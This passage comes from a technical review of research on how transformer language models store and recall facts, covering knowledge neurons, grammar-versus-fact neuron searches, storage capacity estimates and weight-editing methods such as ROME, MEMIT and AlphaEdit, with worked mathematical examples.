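Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found direct support for such a combination in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each component raised or lowered the scores of possible answers to prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads promoted things connected with the Colosseum, including both Italy and Rome. Others promoted countries in general, and a third group did both. The feedforward layers at the last position also promoted many countries, and gave Italy no special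 advantage. The following scores are invented, but they show how the contributions combine:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Feedforward layers at the last position | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +5 | +3 | +2 |

Neither contribution alone picks out Italy, but their sum does. The heads that read the subject can also promote irrelevant answers. One promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt was about his country. The evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts and covers only direct effects on the output, so it doesn't rule out other functions of the late feedforward layers.

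The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what attention contributes. In the capital-city experiments, attention brings in the country and a feedforward layer changes it into the capital. In most of the prompts that Geva and colleagues studied, an attention output already favours the answer itself. The type of relation could explain this difference. Merullo and colleagues found their mechanism only in one-to-one relations, whereas many people share a language and many buildings are in the same country. Comparing both types of relation in the same model would test this explanation.

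Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that enrichment helps explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer questions that start from B. In their explanation, training teaches the model to add information about B at the position of A, but gives it no way to get from B to A. Their evidence is indirect.

### Newer models and other kinds of input

Recent studies have found the same broad pattern outside the GPT models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found important early sites at the entity's tokens and important later sites at the end of the prompt in all the language models it examined. The pattern was similar in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the entity appeared in an image instead of text. Three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, failed to use the early feedforward layers for recall in this way, although the underlying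 language models did. A model can therefore have the necessary weights and still fail to recall a fact if the subject does not reach them in a usable form. Early attention layers also mattered in this study, so the early site does not depend on feedforward layers alone.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens and can attend in both directions. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the feedforward layers, and a late site where attention dominated. A model that attends in both directions can use the relation while it processes the subject, so the early site is not just a consequence of reading the subject first. LLaDA is the better test of this, because Dream started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model, and could have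 inherited the early site from it.

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) found a weaker version of the pattern when SpiritLM, a model for text and speech, received spoken input. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) questions how compact the mechanism is. Redundancy would fit the additive account. The newer evidence supports locating recall at the subject more generally, but it doesn't establish that one layer, let alone one neuron, holds a fact.

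### How many facts fit in the weights

Capacity measurements give an independent reason to doubt that each fact has its own neuron. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, whose details they chose at random. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and the employer determined the city of work. With the number of possibilities for each attribute and one bit for the pronoun, a biography contains

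$$\log_2 67{,}200 + \log_2 200 + \log_2 300 + \log_2 100 + \log_2 263 + 1 \approx 48 \text{ bits},$$

not counting the name. Since the details are random, a model can't predict them from a general pattern.

When training presented each fact 1,000 times, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight. With 100 presentations, they stored about 1 bit. Gated feedforward layers reduced capacity by a factor of 1.3 at 100 presentations but made little difference at 1,000. Models with 32 experts per layer also had a capacity only 1.3 times lower, even though they used 8.8 percent of their weights at a time. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

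A simple construction shows how far this is from one neuron per fact. Suppose an input vector has a coordinate that is 1 if it contains "Michael" and another that is 1 if it contains "Jordan". A neuron that adds the two coordinates and a constant of −1 has the activation

$$\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{Michael}} + x_{\text{Jordan}} - 1)$$

If a neuron's activation is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 when either name is missing, and its value vector makes "basketball" more likely, the neuron stores one fact. In a small GPT-2 model with vectors of length 768, this takes 1,536 weights. At an average of 2 bits per weight, those weights could store 3,072 bits, or about 400 birth cities at 7.6 bits each. If feedforward weights store anywhere near that average, each neuron must contribute to many facts.

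In known constructions, memorised items can also share neurons. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) cites a proof that a ReLU network can memorise *n* discrete labels with about √*n* neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find a different arrangement.

Models without any feedforward layers also stored close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 presentations, the result that is hardest to fit with the usual account. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore measured a capacity of the whole network, not one specific to feedforward layers. These layers may hold most of a typical model's facts partly because they hold most of its weights.

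### Swapping the feedforward weights

A more direct test is to train a model on one dataset, then on another, and then restore only the feedforward weights from the first round of training. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) did this in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, using random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, which contain no grammar or other pattern to learn. Their models had one attention layer followed by a three-layer feedforward network.

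1. Train the model on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps and save its weights.
2. Train it for another 40,000 steps on a new set, after which it has forgotten the first.
3. Combine the new attention weights with the old feedforward weights.
4. Test this hybrid on the first set without further training.

The hybrid predicted the first set better than chance, so the old feedforward weights contained information about particular sequences that the new attention weights could still use. Nguyen and colleagues describe the recovery only as above chance. They did not report the reverse swap, with old attention weights and new feedforward weights, so the experiment can't show how much attention had stored.

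Classifiers could identify new sequences from the attention outputs with more than 80 percent accuracy early in training, but stayed well below 50 percent on the feedforward outputs. Attention seems to have learned a general way to describe a sequence, which the feedforward network then used to predict the next bit. This helps explain why combining the two works, and would also explain why the models learned the second set faster than the first. After the switch to the second set, the largest one-layer model memorised some sequences from a single presentation.

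Nguyen and colleagues estimate a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, which is lower than the estimates by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Dong and colleagues. They count a sequence as memorised only if the model predicts at least 90 percent of its bits, and they note that such choices affect the estimate. Their data, like the random pairs used by Dong and colleagues, resemble arbitrary facts more than word forms.

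### Facts stored in attention

Feedforward layers aren't the only place where a model can store associations. Dana and colleagues proved that a single attention layer, with no feedforward layer at all, can store at least

$$H d_h + d$$

associations between a sequence of tokens and the next token. Here *H* is the number of heads, $d_h$ is the size of each head and *d* is the length of the vectors. The construction uses at most about 4*d* attention weights per association, and a refinement brings this close to 2*d*. A feedforward neuron also has 2*d* weights, so storing one association per neuron costs about the same.

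The team trained small attention-only models to assign a token to each of the 2,500 possible pairs from a vocabulary of 50. The theorem guarantees that a model with 20 heads of size 10 and vectors of length 10 can store 210 associations. The trained models' capacity grew faster than the theorem predicts, in proportion to the number of heads and to the square of the head size.

Large language models appear to store some facts in their attention weights. Geva and colleagues examined cases where an attention output produced the right answer. They found a head whose weights already linked the subject to that answer in 30.2 percent of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. The percentages are only approximate because the team applied each head to the subject's input tokens, whereas in normal use the head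 receives the enriched vector. But a fact may well be stored in both feedforward and attention layers, in which case removing it from the feedforward weights could leave part of it in attention.

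## One neuron search applied to grammar and to facts

Dai and colleagues ran their search for knowledge neurons only on factual prompts, so their results don't show whether such neurons are specific to facts. Niu and colleagues ran the same search on grammatical agreement in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They also applied Meng and colleagues' causal tracing and weight editing to agreement. The search found neurons for grammar much like those for facts. The team concluded that feedforward layers store patterns of word use, which it calls "token expression patterns", rather than knowledge.

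### Minimal pairs as editing targets

A minimal pair is a grammatical phrase and an ungrammatical one that differ in a single feature, such as "this student" and "this students". Niu and colleagues treat each pair like a fact. The word that determines the form is the source, the correct form is the target, and the type of agreement serves as the relation. Here "this" is the source, "student" is the target, and "students" is the wrong alternative. An edit succeeds when the model comes to prefer "students".

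In a grammatical minimal pair, the correct form has exactly one alternative, so the experimenter can measure how far an edit moves the model from one form to the other. Facts have no such obvious alternative, because any other city could replace Ottawa in a sentence about Canada's capital.

The main experiment used 1,000 sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. BERT had to predict the determiner ("those"), while GPT-2 and Llama 2 had to predict the noun or the verb because they can't use the words after a blank. The team took the 283 different determiner-noun combinations in these sentences, inserted each one into all 1,000 sentences, and searched for neurons with high attribution scores across the resulting prompts.

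### A plural neuron and a singular neuron

The table shows how often the search returned each of four BERT neurons, as a share of the combinations with each determiner. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Neuron | this | that | these | those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, no. 2096 | 93% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 9, no. 1094 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A third neuron | 33% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| A fourth neuron | 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

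The first two neurons separate singular from plural. The third separates "this" and "these" from "that" and "those", which would fit nearness better than number, and the fourth is associated with a single word. The search therefore finds neurons that help predict particular determiners, not only neurons that distinguish number.

The choice of singular neuron also took some judgement. Neuron 1835 in layer 11 turned up for at least 90 percent of the combinations with "this" and "that", but the team left it out because it also scored highly on 3 percent of those with "these". (An appendix gives 88 and 81 percent for the chosen neuron instead of 93 and 75.)

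Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of every plural determiner the team tested, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. Most singular determiners became more likely. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" significantly less likely. English grammar doesn't require a plural after "scattered" ("scattered rioting" is fine), but people mostly use the word with plural nouns. "Any", "all" and "unified" showed smaller shifts of the same kind. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a grammatical rule.

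I don't think the result can decide between the two.

People tend to use "scattered" before plural nouns, so training pushes BERT to give the word a higher probability there. Even a model with a perfect plural detector would use that detector to predict "scattered", and removing it would weaken this preference. The experiment does show that the neuron affects more than the words for which grammar requires a plural.

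Suppressing the two number neurons rarely changed BERT's answer. The share of right choices fell from 100 to 94.8 percent in the basic sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 points in three variants with irregular nouns or an added adjective. The team concludes that the rest of the model determines the final choice, which seems right, since the two neurons are among 36,864. They cite similarly weak results for facts, where the editing method of Dai and colleagues produced the requested answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The two tests aren't equivalent, since one suppresses neurons and the other requires a particular new answer.

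Redundancy could also explain the low rate. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons where suppressing either one alone has little effect, but suppressing both clearly lowers the probability of the answer. If the number neurons have such backups, a low flip rate doesn't show that they are unimportant in normal use.

### How similar the scores are

To compare grammar with facts, Niu and colleagues counted the neurons that pass the original 70 percent threshold, before any adjustment. They also measured how similar the attribution scores are from prompt to prompt. Each prompt gives a list of scores, one per neuron. After scaling the *n* lists to length 1 and placing them side by side as a matrix with largest singular value $\sigma_1$, they computed

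$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

This is 1 if all the lists are identical and 0 if they are all perpendicular. The table gives the range over types of determiner agreement and over factual relations.

| | Neurons at 70% | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, grammar | 1.9 to 9.8 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| BERT, facts | 0.2 to 29.0 | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| GPT-2, grammar | 0.06 to 1.3 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| GPT-2, facts | 1.5 to 42.1 | 0.27 to 0.76 |
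| Llama 2, grammar | 3.4 to 4.9 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| Llama 2, facts | 0.04 to 18.1 | 0.16 to 0.80 |

In BERT and Llama 2, the grammar scores fall within the range for facts, but that range is so wide that almost any score would. In GPT-2, every factual relation scored higher than every type of agreement on both measures. The claim that grammar and facts are equally concentrated is therefore much weaker for GPT-2 than for BERT.

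In BERT, the neurons found for grammar and for facts were mostly in the top layers. The team sees this as evidence against the older view that BERT handles syntax in lower layers than meaning, and as a hint that grammar and facts share a mechanism. But the search only scores neurons at the blank, where the lower layers have little information about the answer because attention has not yet brought it in, so any task tested this way would tend to produce neurons near the top.

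Results from GPT-2 support this explanation. For the simplest type of determiner agreement, 21 of the 30 neurons that the team lists are in the first layer. GPT-2 predicts the noun, and the last word it has read is often the determiner, so the relevant information is already available in the first layer. The neurons' location seems to depend at least as much on where the prompt supplies the relevant word as on whether the task is grammatical or factual.

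### Neurons that turn up for almost any prompt

A search can return some of the same neurons for grammar and for facts because those neurons affect many predictions. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tested this in the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers had little in common (Paris, Jupiter, the chemical symbol Au). Four of the eight (1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) also appear in the lists that Niu and colleagues compiled for grammar in the same model.

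Balogh then zeroed each prompt's 20 neurons, and the probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. He concludes that these neurons push the prediction towards function words and don't store facts. He also concludes that attribution methods detect which neurons influence a prediction, and that this influence is wrongly treated as evidence of storage.

The overlap is good evidence for the second point, but the rise in probability is puzzling, because zeroing any one neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability. Either the study ranked neurons without regard to the sign of their scores, or the neurons interact strongly. The study also covers only the last layer of one small model, whereas the original search covered all layers and kept only neurons shared by several wordings of a fact. Balogh accepts that middle layers may promote the right answer.

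Researchers have used the same kind of search for tasks that involve neither grammar nor world knowledge. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) looked for "knowledge neurons" that help language models name the characters in a token. A neuron qualified for a given character position if it ranked in the top 1 percent for at least 75 percent of 1,000 tokens. Because such a neuron helps with so many tokens, it can't be storing the spelling of just one of them.

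### Different neurons for different wordings

If a few neurons store a fact, the search should find the same ones however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured this with a consistency score:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

They classed facts with consistency scores below a cutoff as inconsistent. Three versions of the search agreed on this label for 42 percent of facts in GPT-2, 55 percent in Llama 2 7B and 77 percent in Llama 3 8B. These percentages depend on the cutoff, but consistency was generally low. Even the facts above the cutoff in Llama 3 had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

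Zeroing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact in Llama 3 hardly affected the other wordings. The generalisation score was 0.04, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled perplexity. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact, and that attention determines which ones become active. When they weakened the strongest attention links, the activations of these neurons fell much more than those of other neurons.

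These results are consistent with the model looking up a fact at the subject and then using different neurons to express it, depending on the wording. They are evidence against each fact having a small, fixed set of neurons, but not against facts being stored elsewhere in the feedforward layers. BERT's plural neuron was far more consistent, appearing for every combination with "these" and "those". However, the grammar prompts were an easier test than rewording a question, because they kept the determiner and noun the same and varied only the rest of the sentence.

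### Grammar and fact circuits in decoder models

The argument for one mechanism assumes that if the same methods locate and edit grammar and facts equally well, the model probably handles both in the same way. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested for a shared mechanism more directly by comparing whole circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

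They chose five tasks about linguistic form, such as subject-verb agreement and plurals of invented words, and five about using language, such as naming capitals and tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and feedforward layers that preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance. They then divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number in either:

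| Pair of tasks | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Two tasks about form | 0.15 |
| Two tasks about use | 0.11 |
| One of each | 0.11 |

Two random sets that each contain 2 percent of the connections would overlap by about 0.01, so the circuits share some parts. But the circuits for the form tasks overlap only slightly more with each other than with the circuits for the other tasks, so the model has no single grammar circuit to compare with a single fact circuit.

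Running one task's circuit on another task gave a clearer division. Circuits for form did better on other form tasks than on tasks about use, and circuits for use did better on other use tasks than on form tasks. This is moderate evidence against a single shared mechanism, but it reveals little about individual neurons because the circuits treat each feedforward layer as a single unit. Only the capitals task clearly tests stored facts about the world, though one of the form tasks, completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower", could just as easily count as factual.

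### Tracing and editing agreement

When Niu and colleagues repeated the causal tracing on agreement in GPT-2 XL, the early feedforward site and the late attention site were no longer clearly separate. For subject-verb agreement, the feedforward effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35, later than the attention effect, which peaked around layer 25. They also found a weaker late feedforward effect in factual prompts, and many individual facts didn't show two distinct sites.

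They take this as evidence that the two-site account is too simple. It is also evidence against their own suggestion that grammar and facts share a mechanism, because the average order differs between the two. One would expect attention followed by feedforward layers if attention passes on the subject's number and late neurons then determine the verb form, as in the Pythia circuit.

Niu and colleagues also applied ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues that changes one feedforward layer so that the model produces a new output for a chosen subject. They edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". Niu and colleagues think the edit created a brittle link between particular words rather than changing how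 the model handles agreement.

This result was almost inevitable because ROME ties the change to the subject "the authors". For facts, that is desirable, since changing Canada's capital shouldn't change France's. The example shows that ROME can add an exception for one subject, but not that the model stores agreement separately for each subject. The Pythia circuit also worked for new nouns and verbs, which suggests otherwise.

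### Symmetry and synonyms

Niu and colleagues tested whether an edited fact also holds in reverse. For example, a model edited to output Rome as the capital of Canada should also output Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. They also tested whether editing a person's field of work changes the occupation the model outputs for that person.

| Edit | Test prompt | Success counts if | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
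|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ottawa is the capital of": Canada to Italy | "The capital of Italy is" | Ottawa beats Rome | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| "The capital of Canada is": Ottawa to Rome | "Rome is the capital of" | Canada beats Italy | 25.2% | 33.6% |
| "Anaxagoras works in the field of": philosophy to linguistics | "Anaxagoras is a" | linguist beats philosopher | 52.4% | 58.4% |

The examples represent 234, 703 and 568 facts. The edits succeeded in 96 to 100 percent of cases but mostly failed to carry over to the reversed question.

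The symmetry test is harder than it first appears, because the edit adds a link from Canada to Rome but leaves the old link between Rome and Italy in place. The new answer has to score higher than the old one. The scores also need to be compared with the unedited model's to show how much of the success comes from the edit. The third test, which the team calls a synonym test, also requires a change of word form, from "linguistics" to "linguist", so a failure could come from either the word form or the fact.

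A matrix that stores a list of arbitrary pairs can hold a fact perfectly and still fail the symmetry test. With the single entry $W = o\,s^{\top}$, where *s* and *o* are perpendicular vectors for Canada and Ottawa, it returns Ottawa for Canada but nothing for Ottawa:

$$Wo = o\,(s^{\top}o) = 0$$

To answer both questions, it needs a second entry, $s\,o^{\top}$. A key-value memory with a single entry would fail in one direction, so that failure is not evidence that the memory is empty.

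Ordinary training has the same limitation, known as the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) notes that people also find backward recall harder. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that most methods for editing a model's weights do badly on reversed questions, while stating the new fact in the prompt helps to some extent.

More recent work looks for the cause in the model's representations as well as in the editing method. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) links consistent edits to how a model represents relations internally. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can represent the reverse link at all from whether a reversed question activates it. Models that fill in masked tokens in any order still show reversal failures, so reading from left to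 right can't fully explain them. The 2026 paper's editing method installs keys from both sides of a statement.

### The dispute over the word "knowledge"

Niu and colleagues count something as knowledge only if it survives rewording and reversal, and what feedforward layers store doesn't meet that standard. But whole language models, attention layers included, often fail the reversal test too, so the failure reflects a limit of the model's knowledge in general rather than of the feedforward layers in particular.

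A weaker standard requires only that a component's weights contain the link between a subject and an object, and that the model use it. A one-way link from Canada to Ottawa would meet this standard and would also be a token expression pattern, so the two descriptions are compatible. In the experiments on random data, freezing the feedforward layers removed most of a model's memorisation. This is strong evidence that these layers can store arbitrary links, but it doesn't show that a knowledge neuron search finds them.

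Part of the disagreement is therefore about terminology, but the terms affect what people expect from an edit. Someone who thinks of a stored fact as knowledge would expect a changed capital to show up in the reversed question, but in these tests it did so only about a quarter to a third of the time.

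## Editing facts in layers that also hold grammar

ROME can change Canada's capital without retraining the model because it treats part of a feedforward layer as a lookup table. That part is the second weight matrix, *W*, which turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues take the whole list of activations as a key *k* and the output as its value *v*, so a stored fact is a pair for which *Wk* = *v*. (Earlier, each neuron had its own key. Here one key describes all the neurons at once, and the columns of *W* are the neurons' output vectors.)

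### Inserting one fact

To make the model continue "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", ROME takes three steps:

1. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Canada", and average the activations at the last token. The average is the key $k_*$.
2. Search for a layer output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Canada is a".
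3. Change *W* so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$, with as little effect as possible on other inputs.

The third step has an exact solution. Let $k_1, \dots, k_n$ be the keys of ordinary text, and let $C = \sum_j k_j k_j^{\top}$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. If *W* already fits its stored values as well as a matrix can, a change Δ raises the total squared error by

$$\sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{\top})$$

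The edit should minimise this quantity while moving Canada's output by $r = v_* - Wk_*$. With a vector μ of Lagrange multipliers, the minimum satisfies

$$\Delta C = \mu\, k_*^{\top}, \qquad \Delta k_* = r \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \frac{r\, k_*^{\top} C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every column of Δ is a multiple of *r*, so Δ has rank one. The edit adds *r*, scaled by different amounts, to the output vectors of many neurons.

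### A two-by-two example

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first coordinate of its output favours *Ottawa* and the second favours *Rome*. Two ordinary inputs have the keys (2, 0) and (0, 1), and Canada's key is (2, 1). With the matrix below, Canada's output is (4, 1), and the edit should change it to (0, 5).

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r = \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_* = 2$$

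$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (0, 5) |
| First ordinary input | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Second ordinary input | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 3) |

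The outputs for both ordinary inputs moved by half of *r*. No formula could have left both unchanged, because Canada's key is the sum of the other two keys, so a matrix that preserves their outputs also preserves Canada's. The matrix *C* only reduced the total squared change, from 21.8 to 16. Without it, the two outputs would have moved by 80 and 20 percent of *r*.

### Why other inputs change

For any other input with key *k*, the edit changes the layer's output by

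$$\Delta k = \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}\; r$$

The fraction is 1 for Canada's key and 0 only for keys that have no overlap with it after weighting by $C^{-1}$. Similar subjects tend to have similar keys, so CounterFact includes questions about subjects similar to the edited one. In GPT-2 XL, a single ROME edit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when Meng and colleagues reworded the question. For similar subjects, the true answer was more probable than the inserted one in 78.1 percent of cases before the edit and 75.4 percent after it.

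The formula also applies to words unrelated to facts, such as "keys" and "walked", because the layer uses the same matrix at every position. If a plural detector is active on the edited subject, the edit will usually change that neuron's output vector, and therefore the layer's output for plural nouns. The edited layer may well contain plural detectors, since in Pythia-1B they lay between layers 1 and 12.

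Because *C* comes from running text, it should protect common words as well as facts, but only in proportion to how much they contribute to the sum. A rare irregular plural contributes very little, so the formula allows its output to change much more than that of the word "keys".

Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose 1,000 edits each change an input by 1 percent of *r*. If the changes point in random directions, they total about $0.01\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$ times *r*, the size of one full edit. If they all point the same way, they total 10 times *r*.

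### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts and called the result MEMIT. It no longer requires each new fact to fit exactly. For new keys $q_i$ with desired changes $r_i$, it minimises the error on old and new keys together:

$$\sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert \Delta q_i - r_i \rVert^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \Big(\sum_i r_i q_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(C + \sum_i q_i q_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

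For one fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by *s*/(1 + *s*), where $s = k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$. In the toy layer *s* is 2, so MEMIT would make two thirds of the change. Canada's output would be (1.33, 3.67), which still favors "Rome", but by a smaller margin. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that ROME's edits hold up better than MEMIT's under rewording when only a few facts are edited.

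MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It edits them from lowest to highest, and each layer supplies an equal share of the remaining change. The table compares 10,000 CounterFact edits made together by MEMIT with the same number made one after another by ROME.

| GPT-J | New answer preferred | Reworded question | True answer preferred for similar subjects | Fluency score |
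|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |

ROME's performance had begun to deteriorate by 32 edits. With MEMIT, the fluency score hardly changed, but that score reflects grammar very little. It measures the variety of word pairs and triples in generated text, so it drops when a model repeats itself, but not when it writes "The keys is on the table" instead of "The keys are on the table."

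Human readers can notice differences that automatic scores miss. In the earlier ROME study, 15 volunteers compared text from models with a ROME edit and models that had learned the same fact through a constrained form of ordinary training. They were 1.8 times more likely to find the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to find it more fluent, although the automatic scores were almost identical. The effect is small and based on 50 facts, and the volunteers did not report which kinds of error they noticed.

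### Damage after one edit and after thousands

Sometimes one edit is enough to ruin a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000, and found single edits that caused collapse in each of the three models it edited with ROME on CounterFact.

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL and two generations of Llama, using eight tasks unrelated to the edited facts, including school mathematics, summarisation and finding names in text. A single edit with the knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues, which rewrites a few output vectors, reduced performance on every task to nearly zero. With ROME, performance fluctuated and declined as edits accumulated. MEMIT usually did more damage in larger batches, even when it made all the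 changes in one operation. A stable fluency score therefore does not show that a model's other abilities are intact.

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of general ability after editing to the size of the weight changes. Their method, RECT, keeps the entries of the weight change Δ that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. Models edited this way retained over 94 percent of their editing performance and lost less of their general ability.

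The number of edits a model tolerates depends strongly on the method. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most methods preserve the general abilities of Llama 2 7B only below about 20 edits, while a few remain usable for hundreds. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, the tested models had lost all their stored knowledge. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow decline followed by a sudden one as edits accumulate. The slow phase lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME, but answers about similar subjects still deteriorated throughout.

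None of Gu and colleagues' eight tasks tests grammar directly. A model that answers every question with gibberish has presumably lost some grammar, but the scores can't show whether it lost word forms before, after or at the same time as its other abilities.

### Writing into unused directions

If ordinary text leaves some directions of the key space unused, an editor can write new facts there. Suppose the toy layer has a third neuron that neither ordinary input activates, and Canada's key is (2, 1, 1). The edit can add all of *r* to the third neuron's output vector, which changes Canada's answer to "Rome" and leaves the other two outputs unchanged.

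Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, look for such directions in the matrix *C*. An eigenvector $u_i$ of *C* with eigenvalue zero is a direction that no preserved key uses. Together, these eigenvectors define a projection *P* that removes everything else from an update:

$$P = \sum_{i:\,\lambda_i \approx 0} u_i u_i^{\top}, \qquad P k_j = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (W + \Delta P)k_j = W k_j$$

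If the eigenvalues are exactly zero, the guarantee holds for updates of any size. The method also penalises changes to the keys of earlier edits, so that new facts don't overwrite them. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100:

| Llama 3 8B | New answer preferred | Reworded question | True answer preferred for similar subjects | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
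| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 635 |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 449 |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 437 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 622 |

This is a large improvement, but scores on similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points, so the projection evidently did not protect everything. MEMIT also did far better on GPT-J, where it scored 98.6 percent on new answers, compared with 99.8 percent for AlphaEdit.

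Fang and colleagues tested edited models on CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. AlphaEdit kept the model's score near its original level for 3,000 edits, while the scores of the other methods approached zero after 2,000. But the other methods' scores on sentiment, paraphrase and logical inference fell as well, so the model may simply have stopped giving usable answers. Judging sentences on request is also a different skill from choosing the right verb form while writing.

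### How far the guarantee holds

*C* usually has no zero eigenvalues, so AlphaEdit treats those below about 0.01 as zero. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how much the outputs for preserved keys changed over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit, this change grew steadily and was often larger than with MEMIT.

This result is not very surprising when one fact is inserted exactly, because ROME's formula already gives the smallest possible change on the keys that make up *C*. A projected update that inserts the same fact can at best match it. If Canada's key has only a small component $Pk_*$ in the rarely used directions, an edit restricted to those directions also has to change the weights more to produce the same *r*, and a larger change alters the outputs for other keys more.

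Liu and colleagues attribute much of AlphaEdit's success to the penalty on earlier edits. They prove that retaining past keys keeps the total change to the weights smaller when successive updates do not oppose one another. Replacing the past keys with random ones also limited the change somewhat, but made the edits less effective. Their own method restores the penalty on preserved keys and recalculates the projection about every 1,000 edits. They report that it still works after 10,000 edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) also treats the projection as approximate, because editing methods estimate it from a limited sample of keys, and mentions two other variants, EvoEdit and LOKI.

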